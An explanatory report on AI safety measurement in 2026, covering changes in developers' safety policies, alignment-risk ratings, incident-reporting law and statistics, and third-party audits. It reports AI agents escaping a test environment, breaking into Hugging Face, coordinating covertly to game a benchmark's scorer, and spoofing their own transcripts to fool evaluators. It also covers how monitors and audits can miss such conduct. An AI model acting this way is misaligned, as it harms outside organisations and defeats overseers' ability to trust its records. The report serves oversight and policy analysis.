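The two editions are fairly comparable, because the Institute kept 35 of the indicators. It added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military uses of AI, and one expert joined the panel. Even so, a small difference in score can change a company's grade. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the C+ boundary.

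The index's clearest finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. The evidence for this is good because anyone can compare the old and new documents. Evidence about what happens inside the companies is much weaker, because the Institute can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The Institute also leaves out spending on the security of model weights, because companies disclose too little about it. As a result, model weight security, the practice on which Wang and colleagues found the least evidence, barely affects the grades.

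The grades don't show whether a company's reports comply with the law either. The experts received a guide to California's SB 53 and other laws, but only as background. They also graded whole areas, so there is no separate score for keeping the Seoul commitments.

### When the promise changes

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed this commitment. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in detail.

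| Situation | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a more dangerous level before safeguards are ready | Pause, unless a competitor is going ahead without equivalent safeguards | Explain the decision in a Risk Report; delay only in some cases, such as a clear lead over competitors |
| Protecting model weights from foreign governments | Company commitment at higher capability levels | Recommendation for the whole industry |
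| Models that can automate AI research | Must show that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | The threshold is now a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and this proof is only a recommendation |
| Regular reporting | No overall Risk Report | Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals |

Suppose Anthropic released a model in 2027 without the safeguards that the old policy required, and explained why in a Risk Report. This would probably have breached the old policy but could fully comply with the new one. A count of breaches could therefore fall while the company took more risks. However, the policy rewrite in February doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful then, because the company kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic can also breach the new policy in new ways, such as by publishing a Risk Report late.

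The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought, because an "escape clause" in a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding.

In a smaller example from 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. In the next version of its policy, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may well have led to better tests, but it also meant that a round finished in the fourth or fifth month would no longer be late.

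Anthropic has continued to revise its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which by 8 July had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months. Some of the revisions affect what a safety finding means. In February, a model would cross the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help a capable team make one. Anthropic revised the threshold in May, and by the time it tested Opus 5 in July, a model had to be able to replace the scarce specialists such a project needs. A model that could help significantly but couldn't replace a specialist might have crossed the February threshold but not the July one.

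Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is also separate from its legal obligations. The company has a different document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, so breaking a promise in the policy doesn't necessarily violate either. Williams and Freund think the contents of the Risk Reports look broadly consistent with what California requires in quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The quarterly reports are confidential, so outsiders can't compare the two.

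### From "very low" to "low"

Alignment risk is the risk that a model will enable serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions, rather than through someone misusing it. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Opus 5 in July 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, rated the risk as "low rather than very low". The rating could have risen because the model is more dangerous, because Anthropic learned something new, or because the meaning of "low" and "very low" changed.

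In Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, for which Anthropic had also rated the risk "very low". However, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden tasks without detection and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, which could justify a somewhat higher risk rating.

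But Anthropic says it raised the rating because recent disclosures of models misbehaving during cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain. If so, the rating rose more because of new evidence than because of changes in the model. An incident disclosed in August can show that a developer was too confident in its July rating, even if it chose that rating honestly. The higher rating would then also apply to some earlier models, so a chart of ratings by release date would show the increase too late.

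A change in the scale is harder to rule out. Anthropic attached no probability to "very low" in the Opus 5 card or to "low" in its summary of the September card. By Anthropic's own account, the risk had also risen once already without a change of label. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in February. By July it rated the alignment risk "very low" but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, which came out earlier in the year.

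The description of the harm also changed, from "significantly harmful outcomes" in the July rating to "catastrophic harm" in the September summary. This change can't explain the increase, because catastrophes are a narrower category and should be less likely. New evidence is therefore the best explanation, and the model's greater ability to avoid detection may have contributed.

These ratings can also contain errors or use similar words with different meanings. The summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rated alignment risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the main text. Anyone who copied ratings from the summaries before then would have recorded an increase that never happened. In May, Anthropic (2026) had also used "low" for Opus 4.8, but that rating covered all catastrophic risks from releasing the model, not just alignment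 risk.

### How flexible should safety reporting be?

Developers have a reasonable case for flexibility. The research tasks that Opus 5 outgrew show how quickly a test can become useless, and a rule requiring the same tests every year would produce less and less information. When Anthropic stopped committing to specific tests in 2024, it argued that the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people similarly described voluntary promises as faster and more flexible than legislation.

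Anthropic also argues that a company that pauses alone could fall behind less careful competitors and lose its ability to do safety research. Strict promises can also distort the reports. If admitting that a model is dangerous would force a company to pause, it has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe. A company that can admit to a high risk and carry on may report the risk more honestly.

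Critics answer that this flexibility leaves Anthropic to set its own goals, judge its own progress and choose what to redact. Williams and Freund compare this to grading its own homework. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects because it had selected two and started work on them. Outsiders can't tell how much work that involved.

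Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also disliked the rewrite at first, but came to see it more favourably because they would rather a company be honest about what it will do than leave a promise in its policy that it won't follow. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

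The argument for flexibility is much stronger for tests than for definitions and promises. A company can replace an outdated test without making its old results useless, as Anthropic did when it kept publishing Opus 5's scores on the retired research tasks for comparison. When a company changes a risk threshold, it could likewise judge the next model against both the old and new definitions.

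## Do more reported incidents mean more incidents?

An incident looks like firmer evidence than a risk rating, because something happened on a particular day, often to somebody outside the company. But the number of reports depends on four quantities:

reports = N × d × q × r

N is the number of events, d is the share that somebody detects, q is the share of detected events that meet the reporting definition, and r is the share of those that somebody reports.

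Suppose AI models cause 100 events in a year. Developers detect 40% of them, a quarter of the detected events meet the legal definition of a reportable incident, and developers report 80% of those. The regulator receives eight reports. If better monitoring raises detection to 60%, the regulator receives 12, an increase of 50% with no change in how the models behave. If detection stays at 40% and the number of events doubles, but lawmakers narrow the definition so that only an eighth of detected events meet it, the regulator still receives eight.

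The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If detection and reporting had each improved by 25%, the total would have risen by about 55% without any increase in actual incidents.

### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three laws define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

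- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce that behaviour

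Only the deception category applies before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report the theft.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so an intrusion can count as a serious incident even if it injures nobody.

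| Rule | In force | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
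| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |

The three state laws also give developers 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

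None of these reporting deadlines is counted from when the incident happens. A developer that takes six months to notice an incident can still report it on time, so punctual reports are weak evidence of how well a company monitors its models. New York's rule, as IRMI restates it, also has two possible starting points joined by "or", and a developer might argue for the later one. Illinois's wording doesn't allow that argument.

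### When did OpenAI discover its incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to find the benchmark's answers. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes several dates that could count as the discovery date.

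Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and the company traced this to its agents. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Another alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

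If the discovery on 5 July had met the legal definition and all three state laws had been in force, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the break-in began. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. If the deadlines had instead been counted from 20 July, they would have expired on 23 July and 4 August.

The reporting clauses also don't specify which employees have to know about an incident before the developer counts as having discovered or learned of it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand in early July how significant the agents' messages to one another were, although one of its teams had seen some of this activity in May.

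### Why California received no report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the law also didn't cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta or an earlier case involving OpenAI.

Arnold and Llerena explain why the incident was hard to fit into the deception category. The agents may have been trying to deceive OpenAI or simply using every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, so any deception was probably outside the test's purpose. The hardest requirement to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

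Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, before OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The report says models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work so that the evaluator wouldn't notice they had cheated. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger than it was when Snow spoke. It is still doubtful that the requirement of catastrophic risk is met, so California might well reach the same conclusion today. But Arnold and Llerena are right that a developer may need a full investigation to decide whether an incident qualifies, even though incident reports are meant to give the government that information.

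The EU's rules have a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, while an internal research model carried out most of this break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part, so the duty might still apply if that model was on the EU market. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), on the Chinese business site Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

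The New York State Senate's earlier text of the RAISE Act covered several kinds of "safety incident", including some autonomous behaviour by models, if they provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. That definition might have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but legislators replaced it before the law took effect. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen its own law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If legislators broaden the definition of an incident, California could receive many more reports the following year even if models behave no worse.

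### The incidents of 2026

Several other cases came to light after the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters later linked them to OpenAI. One case involved Google's Gemini, and another the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

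Each delay in the table is counted from the start of the event. Where only the month is available, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delays. Dashes mark missing dates.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to authorities | Publication | Delay until publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI's link on 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days |
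| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | From April | — | — | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| German website | May | — | — | September | 93–152 days |
| Google's Gemini | May | — | — | Confirmed in September | 93–152 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | — | — | September | 63–121 days |

The Hugging Face break-in became public much faster than the others, probably because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published an account without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Three days after that, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

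Hugging Face is also the only party in the table that clearly found an incident first. For the German website, reporters made the first public link to OpenAI. Anthropic announced its own breaches, but that doesn't establish whether the company or one of the three organisations noticed them first.

Four of the five cases had begun by 1 July. A count of confirmed public cases on that date would have missed all four. Dating the cases by publication instead of by event completely changes the trend:

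| Method of dating | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| By start of event | 4 | 1 |
| By publication or confirmation | 0 | 5 |

Incidents appear to surge in the summer when counted by publication date, and to fall steeply when counted by the date they happened. The fall is no more reliable than the surge, because incidents from August and September may not become public until 2027.

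The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. The table lists Anthropic's disclosure in one row, though it involved three organisations. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and used accounts on four other services. A database could reasonably record this as one incident or as five.

### Correcting for late reports

The reporting delay is the time between an incident and its appearance in a count. It makes recent periods look safer than they were, because researchers have had less time to learn about the incidents in them. Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent cases of a disease, and they use past delays to correct for it.

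For example, suppose a database lists 10 incidents for the latest quarter, and at the same stage in earlier quarters it listed half of the eventual total. The best estimate for the latest quarter is then 20. This method works only if reporting delays stay about the same. If developers now disclose incidents faster, the database might already contain 80% of the total, and the right estimate would be 12 or 13.

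Reporting delays probably weren't stable in 2026, because the Hugging Face break-in gave companies a reason to search their old records. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had been finding a small number of cases of its models using exposed login details to get into accounts on other services. Four of the accounts were connected with the Hugging Face break-in and a few with other evaluations. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases within days of OpenAI's first announcement. A search like OpenAI's adds several old incidents to the count at once, which can make the month of the search look unusually dangerous.

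The number of incidents a search finds also depends on the period it covers. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it couldn't establish how often agents misbehaved in May.

Retrospective searches can also provide some of the best evidence of a real change if researchers search old and new records the same way. OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that led to the incident. Most of it was minor, such as looking up answers on public websites. The finding doesn't show that break-ins became more common, but better detection is less likely to explain this increase than it is to explain a rise in an ordinary incident count.

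Official figures will be hard to correct in this way. The law requires California's reporting form to include the date of an incident, but not the date the developer discovered it. The state's annual reports will cover incidents that officials have reviewed since the previous report, so an incident from 2026 could appear in the figures for 2027 or later. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

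The incentive to report can change as well. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026 and opened a public complaints tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers around the same time. If the AI Office hears about more incidents in late 2026 than in 2025, these changes could explain much of the increase. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) predicts that incidents will become more frequent as models become more capable, so some of the increase may well be real.

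### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Correcting for delay accounts for incidents that will eventually become public, but some never will. With two separate lists of incidents, researchers can estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

Suppose developers disclose 12 incidents in a year. Journalists and victims compile their own list of eight, and four incidents are on both lists. Together the lists contain 12 + 8 − 4 = 16 different incidents. The journalists and victims found four of the developers' 12, or a third. If they also found a third of all incidents, their eight imply a total of 24:

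12 × 8 / 4 = 24

About eight incidents would therefore be missing from both lists. This estimate is very rough because the lists are so short. By a standard approximation, the upper end of the 95% range for the total is about 32, and the total can't be lower than the 16 already known.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. In practice, incidents often get onto one list because they were on the other. Suppose journalists found two of the four shared incidents only because developers had announced them. Without those two, the second list would have six incidents and the overlap would be two, so the estimate would rise to 12 × 6 / 2 = 36. This added overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

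The estimate can also be too high if journalists ignore incidents that developers have already announced, because the two lists will then overlap too little. And the method can't estimate the number of incidents that have almost no chance of appearing on either list, such as a model misbehaving inside a company that doesn't monitor it.

The Hugging Face break-in would be on both lists, but OpenAI didn't discover it entirely independently of Hugging Face. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, but the company confirmed the connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

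Researchers also have to recognise when two entries describe the same incident. If they missed one of the four matches in the invented example, the estimate would rise from 24 to 32. From 2027 a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois, but the states will publish only anonymised and aggregated information. Adding the states' totals could count one incident three times, and outsiders usually won't have the details to match the entries.

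### What to divide the count by

Even a complete count of incidents would rise if developers used their models more. To learn whether models are becoming safer, researchers need to divide the number of incidents by the number of opportunities for one to occur.

For incidents during testing, the most useful denominator is probably the number of test runs in which agents could use tools or reach a network. Suppose a developer has five breaches in 10,000 such runs one year and eight in 40,000 the next. The count has risen by 60%, but the rate has fallen from five to two per 10,000 runs. Outsiders still face more breaches, so the developer should publish both figures.

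If the developer monitors only some of its runs, the rate should include only those runs and the breaches found in them. Otherwise the rate would rise whenever the developer expanded its monitoring. For products in public use, the number of tasks that agents attempt would be a better denominator than the number of users, because one user may run thousands of agents. For reports to a regulator, the number of developers the law covers helps show whether an increase came from new companies, though it doesn't account for how much each company uses its models.

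Developers hold most of these figures, and none of the three state laws requires them in an incident report. OpenAI says it has searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour. If it published exactly how many runs it searched and how many breaches it found, then did the same for next year's runs using the same search, outsiders could compare the two breach rates.

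## What do third-party auditors see, and how much assurance do they give?

If OpenAI published those breach rates, an outside auditor would still have to check that its search covered every run and could detect a breach.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring raises an alert whenever an AI agent leaves its test environment, and that an employee reviews every alert within an hour. The auditor and the developer first agree on a scope, such as all the company's agents or only those in cybersecurity tests. The auditor also needs criteria, such as whether an agent counts as having left if it connects to the internet but does nothing there. Brundage and colleagues find that no set of criteria for frontier AI is both generally accepted and detailed enough, so two auditors could examine the same monitoring and reach different verdicts.

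Next, the auditor needs access to the agents' logs, the alerts and the staff who handled them. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer, as auditors do in other industries.

An auditor can rarely read every log, so the size of the sample matters. Suppose agents escape in one run out of every 10,000. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 runs contains no escapes is still 37%:

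(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

The auditor would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one escape. Even then, an escape may leave no trace in the logs. A thorough auditor would therefore also run tests, such as staging escapes to see whether the monitoring raises an alert.

The developer then reviews a draft and can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording any other objections so that readers can see what the developer disputed. In the final opinion, the auditor should state what the audit left out, how confident they are and what reservations they have. The developer's board would normally receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version.

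### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
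| AAL-2 | At least several months; some access to model internals; samples of logs; compute records; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to every model, process and relevant employee | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
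| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company isn't actively lying. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

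For now, auditors can find carelessness but probably not determined deception. Auditors at the lower levels would probably have to trust even a developer's account of its compute use, because tracking all of a company's computation is technically difficult.

Some of the people behind this proposal would benefit if companies adopted it. Six of the 48 authors worked at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, research organisations that test AI models. Five more, including Brundage, worked at AVERI, an institute that promotes audits. Others came from UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard for AI. The paper also counts a METR review among the first AAL-1 audits. These interests are a reason for more caution about the recommendation that every frontier developer should have at least an AAL-1 audit. They cast little doubt on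 the descriptions of what each level could detect, which follow mostly from the access auditors would have.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment from the developers' side. An assessor may check the developer's own tests, try different ones, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks. An assessor who only supplies skills and staff doesn't necessarily check any of the developer's claims, so counting the outside organisations named in system cards could overstate how much independent checking took place.

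Even checks of the developer's own tests differ in what they can find. Repeating a test can expose mistakes in how the developer ran it. Reviewing the test's design can't expose those mistakes, but it might show that a supposed test of bioweapons skills measures only general knowledge of microbiology. The Forum's members decide when to involve assessors and how deeply, whereas Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen their scope if they found something worrying. The Forum's guidance also doesn't cover broader auditing or legal compliance, so a company could follow it without anyone examining how managers approve releases.

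Some companies have internal audit teams that are partly independent of the staff who build products. Brundage and colleagues don't consider these teams independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance, even when a company calls them "independent". An internal team can presumably catch problems earlier than an outside auditor who visits once a year, but its members work for the company they audit.

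### What access have outside testers had?

The Future of Life Institute used company documents and survey answers to compare outside testing of eight developers' models from 2025. It found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The table covers the other five.

| Model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access | Named testers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
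| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 2–3 weeks | No safety filters; no training to refuse harmful requests | Nine | Company approval for pre-release tests |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–5 weeks | No safety filters | None | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Over 5 weeks | No safety filters; no training to refuse harmful requests | None | After company review |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Pre-release versions | Two | After company review |
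| Z.ai's GLM-4.6 | Not given | No safety filters; no training to refuse harmful requests | One | Free to publish after release |

GPT-5's outside testers had roughly AAL-1 access to the model. The EU's Code of Practice goes further and includes access to a model's internal activity in its examples of adequate access. The GPT-5 tests also finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff, too late to prevent harm from that use. Developers often report the figures about third-party testing themselves. xAI reports the longest access, for example, but it doesn't name its testers, so outsiders can't ask them whether this is true.

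Short tests can still find serious problems. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's other defences at first seemed to make the flaws harmless, but the testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time.

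By June 2026, METR could read the raw reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote before answering and could test a version of the model without guardrails. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary METR published (METR, 2026).

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's safety reports. For a pilot report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In 2026 it rejected part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case, partly because the case relied on a survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR didn't conclude that the risk was high. Still, its willingness to publish an unfavourable opinion is good evidence that these reviews aren't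 a formality.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

METR's best-known investigation began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI initially allowed two days, then invited the investigators back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems.

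The investigators studied transcripts of the agents' work and the messages they sent one another. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. Within four hours they had a universal way to cheat on the benchmark. They then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept their cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds from the report that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring software worked, a more specific aim than finding the benchmark's answers.

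Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, which would allow about seven seconds to read each of the 70,000 messages. The reviewers instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the conclusions about motive, which required interpretation.

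The agents had also faked some of the evidence. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. This differs from ordinary accounting fraud because the system under investigation had falsified its own records, possibly without any employee knowing. In October, METR's *Updates* recommended protecting the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems.

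OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, including its scope. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues start from 26 June. Neither period includes the first signs of trouble in May. The investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. That is reassuring about the material they saw, but it doesn't cover anything OpenAI never showed them.

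They also investigated only one incident. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The METR investigation couldn't have confirmed or refuted that allegation.

According to The Decoder, METR had wanted investigations to go further, by tracing misbehaviour back to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months. Six days was enough to reconstruct much of what the agents did, but probably not to establish which part of their training caused it.

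### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to its own risk teams'. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team much as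 they would with colleagues.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of the company's August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also brought in Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. By 5 November METR had published reviews of two other chapters of the August report, but METR doesn't link them to the six people inside the company in its list of publications.

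OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms.

| Assessor | Task | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months, with a team of six | Restricted contact with staff |
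| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | One training run; a wider check of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Not given | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

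This access is useful, but it comes with restrictions that few employees face. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

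OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Developers also have reason to worry about assessors' security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

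Formal access may not help auditors much if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees, and two of them believe this was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

Mowshowitz's most serious criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could find that a model behaves well without learning whether managers would delay a release if it behaved badly.

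### How can a company pass an audit while its controls fail?

OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. An auditor who checked only that OpenAI had a monitoring tool and that staff responded to its alerts could have passed both controls. To find the weakness, the auditor would also have had to ask whether staff understood the alert and made a good decision.

Auditors can check safety controls better by attacking them than by reading about them. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. A document review would probably have recorded that both companies monitor their agents and missed the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's yearly outside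 check of whether it follows its main procedures could miss them too.

An auditor can also miss risks by examining only one model, version or component. Brundage and colleagues warn that a well-behaved public model may give a misleading picture of a company that runs riskier models internally. A company can change a model's tools or filters after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a product's defenses offer little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights.

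METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how narrow a model test can be. METR published it on 26 June, about two weeks before the model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. METR used API access to measure the model's ability at software tasks, among other things. Even a perfect evaluation of this kind could have missed what OpenAI's agents were doing inside the company.

### Does a model behave the same way outside the test?

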